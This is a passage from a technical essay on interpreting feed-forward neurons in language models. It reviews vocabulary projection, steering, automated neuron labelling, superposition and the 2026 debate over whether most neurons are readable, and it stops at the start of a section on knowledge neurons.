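Geva and colleagues studied the 16-layer Wikipedia model from the 2021 paper and the 12-layer version of GPT-2, which has 3,072 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They randomly chose ten output vectors from each layer, 280 in all, and gave graduate students the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each. The students looked for patterns shared by at least four tokens and labelled each pattern as semantic, syntactic or, in the Wikipedia model, names. They spent an average of 8.5 minutes on each vector.

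In the Wikipedia model, 55 percent of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 37 percent in GPT-2. One GPT-2 vector promoted "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The average vector had 1.5 patterns in the Wikipedia model and 1.1 in GPT-2. These patterns occurred in every layer, unlike the agreement with following words in the 2021 paper.

This time there was a control of ten random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones. Of the random vectors' top tokens, 23 percent fitted a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 16 percent did in GPT-2. The gap between real and random vectors is wider for semantic patterns alone. In GPT-2, 24.9 percent of the real vectors' top tokens fitted a semantic pattern, against 4 percent for random vectors. All the patterns in the Wikipedia model's random vectors were names, which are very common in its vocabulary. Annotators' willingness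 to find patterns therefore doesn't fully explain the readable lists, though ten vectors make a small control group.

The labels are still rough. The paper prints only one annotation in full, for neuron 1090 in layer 6 of the Wikipedia model. In it, the student put 24 of the 30 words under positions and directions, including "ahead", "rear" and "upstream". A second pattern, naming, has only three words, though the instructions require at least four. The student also left out "hind", which belongs with "rear", probably because the definition supplied with it described a fish.

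Students also read the projections of whole layer outputs, the sums that the model adds to the residual stream. Apart from stop words and punctuation, only 20 percent of the top tokens fitted a pattern in the Wikipedia model and 12 percent in GPT-2. Geva and colleagues conclude that we have to break a layer's output into its parts to understand it. But the next layer receives the sum, so a readable list of tokens for one neuron may describe an effect that other neurons largely cancel or outweigh.

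### How the strongest neurons move the leading words

For the next measurements, Geva and colleagues ranked the neurons in each layer by the size of the activation multiplied by the length of the output vector, and called the top ten dominant. They used 2,000 random examples from text that neither model had trained on. The GPT-2 in these measurements is a larger version, with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each.

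Ten neurons are 0.24 percent of such a layer. If we multiply each neuron's activation by the length of its vector and add up the results, the ten typically account for about 5 percent of the total, and for over 10 percent in some layers. These figures understate their share of the layer's output, because many small vectors that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. For example, suppose the ten scaled vectors have equal lengths that total 5, and the other 4,086 have equal lengths that total 95. If their directions are unrelated, their squared lengths add, and the ten account for about 53 percent of the output's squared length. In real models, the lengths vary and the directions are not unrelated, and the shares that Ye and colleagues measured directly in larger models were well below 53 percent.

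Geva and colleagues then compared two kinds of event. In one, a feed-forward layer lifts the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays, as when "dog" moves from third to first. There were 1,184 of these in the Wikipedia model and 1,579 in GPT-2. In the other, the leading word loses its place, as when "cow" drops from first to fifth. They found 1,909 and 1,996 of those. For each event they recorded what the ten dominant neurons added to the word's logit:

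| Model and word | Highest of the ten | Mean | Lowest of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, promoted word | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, displaced word | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| Wikipedia model, promoted word | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| Wikipedia model, displaced word | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

The corresponding figures for ten random neurons from the same layer were all between −0.2 and 0.2. Geva and colleagues infer that feed-forward layers work by promotion. On their account, a few dominant neurons raise the score of the new top word, and the previous top word drops because it gets no such increase.

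A word that has just become the top prediction must have gained on its rivals, so high scores for promoted words are partly a result of how the comparison is set up. The near-zero mean for displaced words is more informative, but to conclude that the neurons had little effect on those words, we would also need to know that they added about zero to the typical rival, which the table doesn't report.

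The two models also differ more than the shared conclusion implies. In GPT-2, the ten dominant neurons together add about 13 to the promoted word's score (before the final normalisation, which rescales it). In the Wikipedia model, the ten add less than 0.1, which multiplies the word's unnormalised probability by less than 1.11. One of them adds 1.2 on average, but the other nine cancel nearly all of it, so explaining the prediction by that neuron alone would describe an effect that mostly didn't reach the output. Either the ten lowered the scores of competing words, or most of the promotion came from the 4,086 neurons outside the group.

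In the last few layers of both models, some dominant neurons strongly lower the leading word's score. To find the neurons behind these extreme scores, Geva and colleagues sorted each model's output vectors into 10,000 clusters by direction. A few clusters, with under 2 percent of the vectors, accounted for the extreme scores. Some of these clusters are spread over all layers and promote very common words, while others are in the upper layers and promote very unlikely ones. These neurons mostly activate when the input has three tokens or fewer, or when the next token is obvious, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence.

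Neurons that promote unlikely words can be highly active and still barely affect the prediction. If a token has a probability of one in a billion, adding 5 to its logit raises the probability only to about one in seven million. Geva and colleagues suggest that such neurons pass along an already settled prediction without changing its top words.

### Less toxic text and fewer layers

If neurons promote words, increasing their activations should change what the model writes. Geva and colleagues searched GPT-2's projections for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten neurons by hand in under five minutes. One neuron's top tokens are mostly forms of "thank", and another's include "peaceful", "stable" and "calm". They fixed all ten activations at 3, a relatively high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts known to draw out toxic text. Perspective, an automatic classifier, then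 scored the 20-token continuations for toxicity.

The share of toxic continuations dropped from 58.5 to 30.8 percent, while blocking a list of banned words reduced it only to 46.9 percent. Language modelling became somewhat worse, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. In a second test, ten neurons were drawn at random from those whose top words Perspective had rated harmless, and setting them to 3 reduced the share only to 52.7 percent. So the effect came mostly from which words the neurons promote rather than from disturbing ten neurons.

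Like other amplification tests, this experiment shows that the output vectors can push text in the direction their projections suggest, but not that the ten neurons normally keep GPT-2's text from being toxic. Testing that would require zeroing the neurons on prompts where they are already active and checking whether the text becomes more toxic. The experiment also doesn't identify which neurons produce the toxic text.

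The other application saves computation. A model often settles on its final top word before the last layer, and Geva and colleagues tried to detect this from the ten dominant neurons. At each layer of the Wikipedia model, their rule checks which clusters the ten belong to. If that set of clusters is more like the sets recorded after the prediction had settled than those recorded before, the model stops there. The top word at that point matched the full model's in 94.1 percent of examples, and the rule skipped an average of 3.2 of the 16 layers.

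The experimenters removed only the later layers here. They used the dominant neurons as an indicator that those layers weren't needed, and the neurons could be a good indicator without causing the prediction. A simple classifier using the residual stream before the feed-forward layer did about as well, with 94.4 percent accuracy and 3.0 layers saved, so the information wasn't specific to the neurons.

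### Whether the layers share one space

Vocabulary projection reads an output vector from, say, layer 5 with a matrix that the model applies only after its last layer. Normalisation is one possible obstacle. Geva and colleagues normalised each GPT-2 output vector before projecting it and compared the top 30 tokens with the original list. The two lists shared 64.5 percent of all the tokens on either list, or 23 or 24 tokens out of 30, so normalisation changes the individual tokens on a list more than its theme.

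A more serious worry is that later layers may transform what the neuron wrote. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, read output vectors with a tool that takes this into account, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which a 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread introduced. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the calculation behind it: nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, record how the final layer moves in response, and average over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix Jℓ. With E as the output embedding matrix, the two readings of an output vector v are

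- vocabulary projection: E v
- J-lens: E Jℓ v

If later layers only passed the vector along, Jℓ would leave it unchanged and the readings would be the same. The J-lens includes the average indirect effect through later layers, but the effect on a particular prompt may be quite different from that average.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. If each layer encoded meaning differently, a moved vector would turn into noise or mean something else. This finding is better evidence for a shared space than readable word lists are, because it depends on how the model responds to the vector and not on how an annotator interprets it. It also makes it reasonable to compare output vectors from different layers, as the 2022 paper did when it clustered them.

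Even in a shared space, however, a neuron's projection doesn't always predict the next word. The Transformer Circuits Thread article describes the contents that the J-lens picks out as words for concepts the model is working with, rather than repeats of the input or predictions of the next token. For example, a neuron in a middle layer might add "France" to the stream so that a later layer can produce "Paris". Its projection would accurately show what the neuron wrote but would mislead a reader about its effect on the output.

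### Splitting one output vector into channels

A top-30 list can also omit part of what an output vector contains. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits single neurons into several directions, called vocabulary channels. Its method, ROTATE, uses only the model's weights, without running the model on text.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest. An output vector that strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the others has a high-kurtosis projection. Earlier research had identified neurons that each promote a single clear concept, and in Llama-2-7B the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers. ROTATE starts from a neuron's weight vector and rotates it to increase the kurtosis of its projection, with a penalty for moving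 too far from the original. The resulting direction is the first channel. ROTATE then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times in all.

Avrahamy and colleagues applied this method to 100 random neurons in each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Llama-3.1-8B. In Llama they used only layers 18 and 22, where the residual stream lines up well with the output embeddings. They included layer 4 of Gemma because that model uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings.

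To ablate a channel c, scaled to length 1, they subtracted its share from the neuron's vector v:

v′ = v − (v · c) c

They did this separately for input and output channels. For input channels, they used the gate vector and matched each of a neuron's top 1,000 examples to the channel that best aligned with it. Removing the matching channel drove the neuron's activation on those texts towards zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. The same neuron therefore fires on different texts because of different parts of its gate vector. Those parts were harder to describe in words. When a language model wrote texts to fit a channel's description, the neuron fired reliably more on them than on unrelated texts for 46 to 71 percent of channels, depending on the layer, compared with 17 to 25 percent for random channels.

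On the output side, they inserted the neuron's output vector into a prompt that leads the model to name whatever it is given, and counted how often the answers contained a channel's top 50 tokens. Removing that channel from the vector cut the count by 87 to 90 percent, while removing a different channel raised it by 14 to 24 percent on average. The drop is partly algebraic, because subtracting a direction from a vector necessarily lowers the scores of the tokens that depend on it. The rise varied widely, with a standard deviation of 55 to 60 percentage points, so removing one channel must often have considerably changed how often another's tokens appeared. Because the model was naming an inserted vector, the test doesn't show how much any channel contributes to predictions on ordinary text.

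When a neuron fires, it adds all its output channels at once, in fixed proportions, so the model can't use one without the others, even though an analyst can separate them. This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap's estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Both can be right if a neuron's channels are mostly variations on one theme, or if only one or two are large enough to matter. ROTATE also searches for as many rounds as the experimenter sets, so the number of channels it finds isn't a count of the neuron's meanings.

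### Neurons that a list of top words misrepresents

The derivation left out the final normalisation, and some neurons seem to work mainly through it. The model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. If a neuron adds a vector that is nearly perpendicular to every token's embedding, its projection onto the vocabulary is close to zero for every token. But the stream becomes longer, so the model divides by a larger number and every logit shrinks. Say the stream has length 20 and the right token's logit is 2.5 higher than its rival's, which gives the right token a probability of 92 percent. A neuron that adds a perpendicular vector of length 15 increases the stream's length to 25. The lead shrinks to 2.0 and the probability falls to 88 percent, though the ranking of tokens stays the same.

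In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) studied neurons of this kind, called entropy neurons, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their output vectors are unusually long, so ranking neurons by activation times vector length tends to favour them, but reading their top words is of little use. Ablating them changes the model's confidence but seldom its top token, so counting only changed answers would miss their effect, while measuring KL divergence would detect it.

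The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. This moves the prediction towards or away from one based on token frequencies alone, without any context. The clusters in the 2022 paper that promote common or rare words may be related to these neurons.

Suppression neurons are easier to find if one looks at both the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens in the projection. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared neuron activations across 100 million tokens in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Between 1 and 5 percent of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that activated on the same inputs. Some neurons strongly lower the scores of a coherent set of tokens, such as years, and hardly affect the rest. The highest-scoring tokens for such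 a neuron are the ones it lowers least, so they may look like noise.

Suppression neurons also tend to activate more when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, presumably because they fire when such a token is plausible but uncertain. A neuron that makes years less likely can therefore fire just before a year, and someone who saw this would naturally conclude that it helped to produce the year.

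The sign of the activation can cause the same mistake. Geva and colleagues noticed that some of GPT-2's dominant neurons had negative activations. The sign matters less in GPT-2 than in gated models, because GPT-2's nonlinear function never goes below about −0.17.

### Steering a model with output vectors

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, applied the idea behind the toxicity experiment more widely. They used neurons' output vectors as steering vectors, which are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the neurons' top examples, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. In open-weight models, the output vectors steered about as well as methods that need training. A misread neuron would usually have changed the behaviour in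 some other way, so this result is evidence that people and programs can tell what many output vectors do.

Steering usually changes the residual stream more than a neuron does by itself. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, shows the effects of strong steering. Its makers added the output vector of each of Qwen3-8B's 442,368 neurons in turn, once with each sign, and asked the model who it was. They first scaled each vector to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, then reduced it if the reply was incoherent. In about 4 percent of the replies, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI, according to labels from another language model. When steered along the output vector of neuron 271 in layer 7, it introduced itself as a smallpox virus. This does not show that the neuron normally handles the model's sense of identity.

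A vector's effect can even change with the strength at which it is added. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer well towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. These vectors were trained to have these effects, so the effects of ordinary output vectors may well be more consistent. But a neuron that makes a model more polite at twenty times its usual activation could have a different effect at its usual activation.

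## Describing a neuron from the texts that activate it most

A vocabulary projection describes what a neuron adds to the residual stream, whereas most descriptions of neurons are based on the texts that activate them. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a neuron most and writes a short label, such as "names of US states". An explanation that points to the most active neurons on a prompt usually consists of a few of these labels. But a label may be wrong for other kinds of text or for activations below the very highest, and it may leave out what the neuron adds to the residual stream.

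### Labels that change with the texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that a label can depend heavily on the collection of texts used to produce it. They studied single coordinates of the final layer of BERT, an earlier Google language model. A coordinate's top examples in one collection of sentences seemed to share a simple meaning, but that meaning did not fit its top examples in a different collection. According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns for each coordinate across four collections, where an average of 1 would have meant the same pattern in all four.

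Sentences from the same collection also tended to lie close together in BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction depend partly on which regions of the space the collection covers. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish directions that have a meaning only within one collection from directions that have the same meaning in every collection. They found some evidence of the second kind and recommended testing every label on several collections.

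### Explain, simulate, score

Reading top examples by hand takes too long for hundreds of thousands of neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps. GPT-4 reads five top examples of 64 tokens each and writes an explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some new text, it predicts the neuron's activation on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and about 0 for a useless explanation.

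Large activations dominate a correlation. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one token and weakly on another, and two explanations each catch one of them:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Guess from explanation X | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Guess from explanation Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |

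Explanation X scores almost perfectly although it misses one of the two things that activate the neuron.

Even with this leniency, only about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33 percent, scored 0.8 or more. In announcing the method, OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 wrote worse ones than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated counterexamples and revised its explanations, but fell as the models being explained got larger, so the method looked unpromising for modern models. In the same announcement, Leike, Wu and colleagues warned that even a high-scoring explanation only describes a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

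A high score for a label doesn't guarantee that the neuron has one meaning. *DUNE* (2026) gives three examples from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, using a later scoring method. One neuron responds to web styling code and conversational prose, and its label scores 0.64. Another responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and its label scores 0.79. A third responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, and its label scores 0.93.

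In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) held GPT-4's explanations to a stricter standard. They read a label as the claim that a neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. The label "planets" is therefore wrong if the neuron doesn't fire on "Neptune", or if it fires on "mercury" when the word means the metal. Top examples can't reveal that a neuron fails to fire on "Neptune", because they include only texts on which it fired. Huang and colleagues also intervened on neurons to test whether the labelled concept affects the model's later computation through them. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little to no causal efficacy.

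The intervention result is the bigger problem for explaining a prediction, but even a correct label can fail this test if other neurons carry the same information. Such redundancy can't explain the errors about when neurons fire.

### Superposition as the proposed cause

*Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, reported similarly poor results for a small one-layer model. A rater scored neurons from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, which, Cammarata explains, means the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron. The paper attributed this to superposition, an idea Anthropic researchers had developed a year earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

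A small example shows how superposition would produce such neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each concept by activating two of them. The six possible pairs can represent six concepts. If "cats" activates neurons 1 and 2 and "cars" activates neurons 1 and 3, the top examples for neuron 1 will mix cats and cars. Its label will look arbitrary, even though the four neurons together identify the concept when only one is present. The code becomes ambiguous when concepts occur together. "Cats" and the concept for neurons 3 and 4 together activate all four neurons, but so do "cars" and the concept for neurons 2 and 4. Superposition therefore works only if each concept is rare. *Towards Monosemanticity* trained a sparse autoencoder to recover the concepts from the combinations of neurons.

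The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the observation that neurons are polysemantic from superposition as an explanation for it, because a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. A researcher can also accept that a neuron is polysemantic and give it more than one label. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats a neuron's high-activation texts as a mixture of several groups and describes each group separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that a small set of other neurons, active at the same time, may identify which group applies. If so, a list of the most active neurons could be easier to interpret than any single neuron on it, because each would narrow down what the others mean.

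### Cammarata's case that most neurons have one job

Cammarata, who started the 2023 project at OpenAI, now rejects the superposition account and estimates that most neurons in modern language models are readable. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire, as do Tigges and colleagues, who published a companion paper in November 2026. They are assessing their own company's approach, and there is money at stake. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

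The essay's estimate comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two poles. Roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. A neuron that fires positively on tax law and negatively on birdsong would count as two poles with one job each, so the share of neurons with one job must be lower than 90 percent unless a neuron's two poles usually do related things. Counting by pole is reasonable for explaining a prediction, because we can see which sign the activation has on the prompt.

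Cammarata cautions that the number depends on the layer, on what counts as "one thing", and above all on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. Keeping the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations can select quite different texts from keeping those above half its maximum. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump, but its weaker activations also include MAGA hats and people connected to him. When only strong activations were counted, closer to 97 percent of poles avoided arbitrary mixtures, though the samples were small. Cammarata considers a single score rather unimportant but kept it because early reviewers felt lost without one.

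Labelling tools can also make a neuron look less consistent than it is. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of those cases it was detecting that "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it considered only the preceding text.

According to the essay, most of what remains is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron learns to detect new patterns during training, each developing from an earlier one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last patterns unrelated. Under superposition, they would share a neuron only because they seldom occur together.

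This account needs a strict test because an imaginative reader can find a chain of associations between almost any two things after the fact, including cats and cars. A better check is to follow neurons through training. If the account is right, each offshoot should appear after the meaning it grew from, through a link visible at that stage. Cammarata has done this and says the pattern holds in every case examined so far. The evidence would be more convincing if people judged the real groupings against random ones without knowing which were which.

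Much of the argument against superposition comes from image models. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and car fronts. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises Cammarata's reading that the neuron responds to a V shape common to both. When Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and data, 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret, up from almost none. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible, though the small ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Varying the size is a good test because, under superposition, networks with fewer neurons should have more unrelated mixtures. But an image classifier has a much narrower task than a language model.

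Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches part of the same conclusion with a different argument. Linsefors expects a well-trained transformer to use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its feed-forward neurons. The stream needs compression more. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a vector of only 4,096 numbers. Superposition also makes features interfere with each other, and using it everywhere would create too much noise. If Linsefors is right, sparse autoencoders may still be necessary for reading the stream even if they aren't for reading neurons.

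### Grouping a neuron's firings by their role

Whether two texts concern "the same thing" is a matter of judgement. Tigges and colleagues try to rely less on judgement by grouping a neuron's firings by what happens inside the model. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few groups of neurons, called experts. For each firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons used the output. This gives a small circuit around the neuron. They then cluster the circuits from many firings and call each cluster a mode.

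Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal weight than the rest. When several modes mattered, there were only a few. One neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for "tornado". The words look alike although their topics are unrelated, which is the sort of link we would expect from recursive generalization. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

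Weighting modes by their total causal effect works better for describing a neuron in general than for explaining one prediction. If a prompt about a tornado activates the Colorado neuron, the main label will mislead us on that prompt, even if the second mode matters little overall. We would have to check which mode is active, which we can do using the circuit around the neuron.

Clustering will produce groups from almost any data, so as a baseline, Tigges and colleagues run the same analysis on random directions in the model's internal space. If these directions also had one dominant mode, the result for neurons would reflect the clustering method or language rather than neurons themselves. BERT's coordinates did no better than random directions in the comparison by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

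### What 95 percent and 73 percent measure

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. They then tested how well a separate language model, the judge, could predict the neuron's behavior from that description.

In the detection test, the judge decides whether the neuron fires in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the other passages were random text, which is easy to rule out because most of it has nothing to do with the neuron's subject. A judge told that the Colorado neuron responds to "places in the western United States" would rarely confuse its texts with random ones, even though that description is too broad. A harder test would use passages about Utah instead of random text.

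The share of flagged passages that are false positives also depends on how often the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 100, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. In 10,000 passages, the judge will correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900. Only about 16 percent of the flagged passages will contain a firing. A label can therefore have high detection accuracy and still produce many of the false positives that Huang and colleagues counted against the older labels.

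*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports much worse results from a similar test on ordinary neurons. GPT-4o-mini described 100 randomly chosen neurons from their top examples, then sorted 20 new texts for each, 10 on which the neuron fired and 10 on which it did not. Guessing would be 50 percent accurate. Accuracy was 86.6 percent for a model trained to use only a few neurons at a time, a 43 percent relative improvement over an ordinary model with the same loss, which implies about 61 percent for the ordinary model. The gap between 61 and 95 percent could come from the models or from the descriptions, since a single reading by a small language model is a much weaker method than a series of experiments by an agent.

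The simulation test is closer to a causal test. The experimenters ablate the neuron, which damages the model's predictions. The judge then uses the description to simulate the neuron's activation token by token, and the experimenters measure how much of the damage the simulated values repair. At high activations, the simulated values repaired 73 percent of the restorable damage. Restorable damage is the most that could be repaired. If ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and 0.08 of that was restorable, repairing 73 percent would lower the loss by 0.058, leaving it 0.042 above its original value.

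This is a better measure than the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, because it weights errors by the harm they do. But it tests only how well the description predicts the neuron's activation. The simulated activation multiplies the neuron's real output vector, so a description could pass without mentioning what the neuron writes. The measure also covers only strong firings, and Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. A neuron can be among the most active on a prompt while well below its own usual peak, and the 73 percent doesn't apply in that case.

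The agents also wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is hard to do from a wrong description, because one that fit the top examples by chance would give little idea of how to write a text that activates the neuron more.

### One output for two unrelated prompts

Shone and Dunlap ask what a neuron contributes rather than what makes it fire. Their main example is the Llama neuron that promotes "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, the neuron is clearly polysemantic, since computer security and the New Testament are unrelated, but its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

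A label based on this neuron's largest positive activations would describe texts on which it has almost no effect, because its gate is open only when its activations are negative. A gated neuron's activation is Swish(x · g) × (x · k). Suppose x · g is 4 and x · k is −2. Swish(4) is about 3.93, so the activation is about −7.9. If one unit of activation lowers the logit of "John" by 0.3, the neuron raises that logit by about 2.4, which multiplies the odds of "John" by more than 10 against any token the neuron doesn't affect. If x · g were −1 instead, the gate would be nearly closed, the activation would be about +0.5, and the neuron would lower the logit of "John" by only 0.16.

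The neuron's automated description understandably doesn't mention "John", because the name is the answer and may not have appeared in the text when the neuron fires. Cammarata's tool similarly missed that "boat" came next. Earlier research cited in *Circuit Insights* (2025) found that labels can improve if the labeller also looks at what a unit promotes.

Shone and Dunlap's estimate of about 1 percent or fewer covers only cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, so what a neuron adds when it fires can usually be read as one concept. The estimate doesn't rule out neurons that fire on unrelated inputs, such as "John", but what a neuron adds matters more for explaining a prediction than what it fires on. Deciding which concepts are unrelated again takes judgement.

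The two approaches can describe the same neuron differently. Different earlier neurons presumably activate the "John" neuron in the two cases, so the method of Tigges and colleagues might assign it two modes, even though the neuron writes the same vector in both. We need both descriptions for a full explanation, because "promotes John" explains the neuron's effect on the output but not why the model predicted "John", which depends on the earlier neurons.

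There is also some practical evidence that labels hold for new texts. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons as they had for their steering experiments, then used them to detect harmful text without any training. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoder features

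If superposition makes neurons unreadable, the features of a sparse autoencoder should be much easier to label. Ye and colleagues compared the two with the same tests. In one, a language model summarised what activates a unit and then predicted from the summary whether the unit would fire on new text. The scores below are for a middle layer of each model:

| Units | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
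| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Neurons, keeping the 10 most active per token | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random, untrained weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons are nearly as interpretable as SAE features, and on these averages the difference is small. But the last row shows that, compared with untrained neurons in Gemma, trained neurons score only 0.03 higher, while SAE features score 0.10 higher. A label for a meaningless unit already scores 0.68, so most of the score in every row reflects little of what training produced. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which get similar scores whether they are trained on random networks or real ones.

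Keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token nearly closed the gap with SAE features. This fits the claim by Tigges and colleagues that strong firings are the easiest to describe. The test measures only how predictable the neurons' firing is, so it doesn't show that those ten neurons produce the model's prediction.

The annotator who saw a clear pattern in only 14 of 50 Gemma neurons also judged 50 SAE features and 50 features from a transcoder, a related network that imitates a whole feed-forward layer. Without being told which were which, the annotator saw a clear pattern in 15 of the SAE features and 27 of the transcoder features. Neurons and SAE features scored about the same because most of both showed no clear pattern. The blinding was imperfect, since in a separate task the annotator correctly identified 86 percent of the ordinary neurons from the size and variability of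 their activations.

Fourteen out of 50, or 28 percent, is far below Cammarata's 90 percent. Gemma-2-2B is much smaller than Qwen3-32B, and the annotator had only ten texts per unit and no experiments. The top examples also came only from positive activations, so a neuron whose effect comes from negative activations, like the "John" neuron, would probably have looked meaningless. These differences could plausibly explain much of the gap, but nobody has applied both methods to the same neurons.

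### Objections to the 2026 claims

Chris Potts of Stanford, who also worked on the 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Cammarata does describe it as a working hypothesis, and the paper by Tigges and colleagues has since added experiments. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Even accurate labels for most neurons wouldn't fully answer Hilton's objection, because they wouldn't explain how the neurons work together to compute an answer.

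A neuron in a mixture-of-experts model can also look selective because of which tokens the router sends it. For example, a neuron that only receives tokens from computer code has little chance to respond to anything else. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens a neuron's strongest activations fall on. The neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, sorted the same tokens, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting.

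This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues used. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on that model, and notes that the model's router depends much less on which token it is routing. Cammarata also reports similar results for models without routers, including Qwen3-32B, so routing can't be the whole explanation. But if the router helps separate meanings, an explanation of a prediction should include the router's choice of experts.

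testingthewaters regrets that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques apply to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are not public, but thinks it reasonable to expect that at least some of the work transfers directly. The same critic's concern about which prompts researchers study brings back the problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. A label tested against random text may be right about ordinary prompts and still miss a rare mode that matters on an unusual one. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90 percent figure independently.

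## Neurons said to store facts

Some researchers claim that a few neurons store a particular fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to find such neurons, which it calls knowledge neurons, and reports the effects of intervening on them. As a baseline, the same interventions were run on highly active neurons, so the experiments directly test whether high activation is a good guide to what causes a prediction.

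### How the search works

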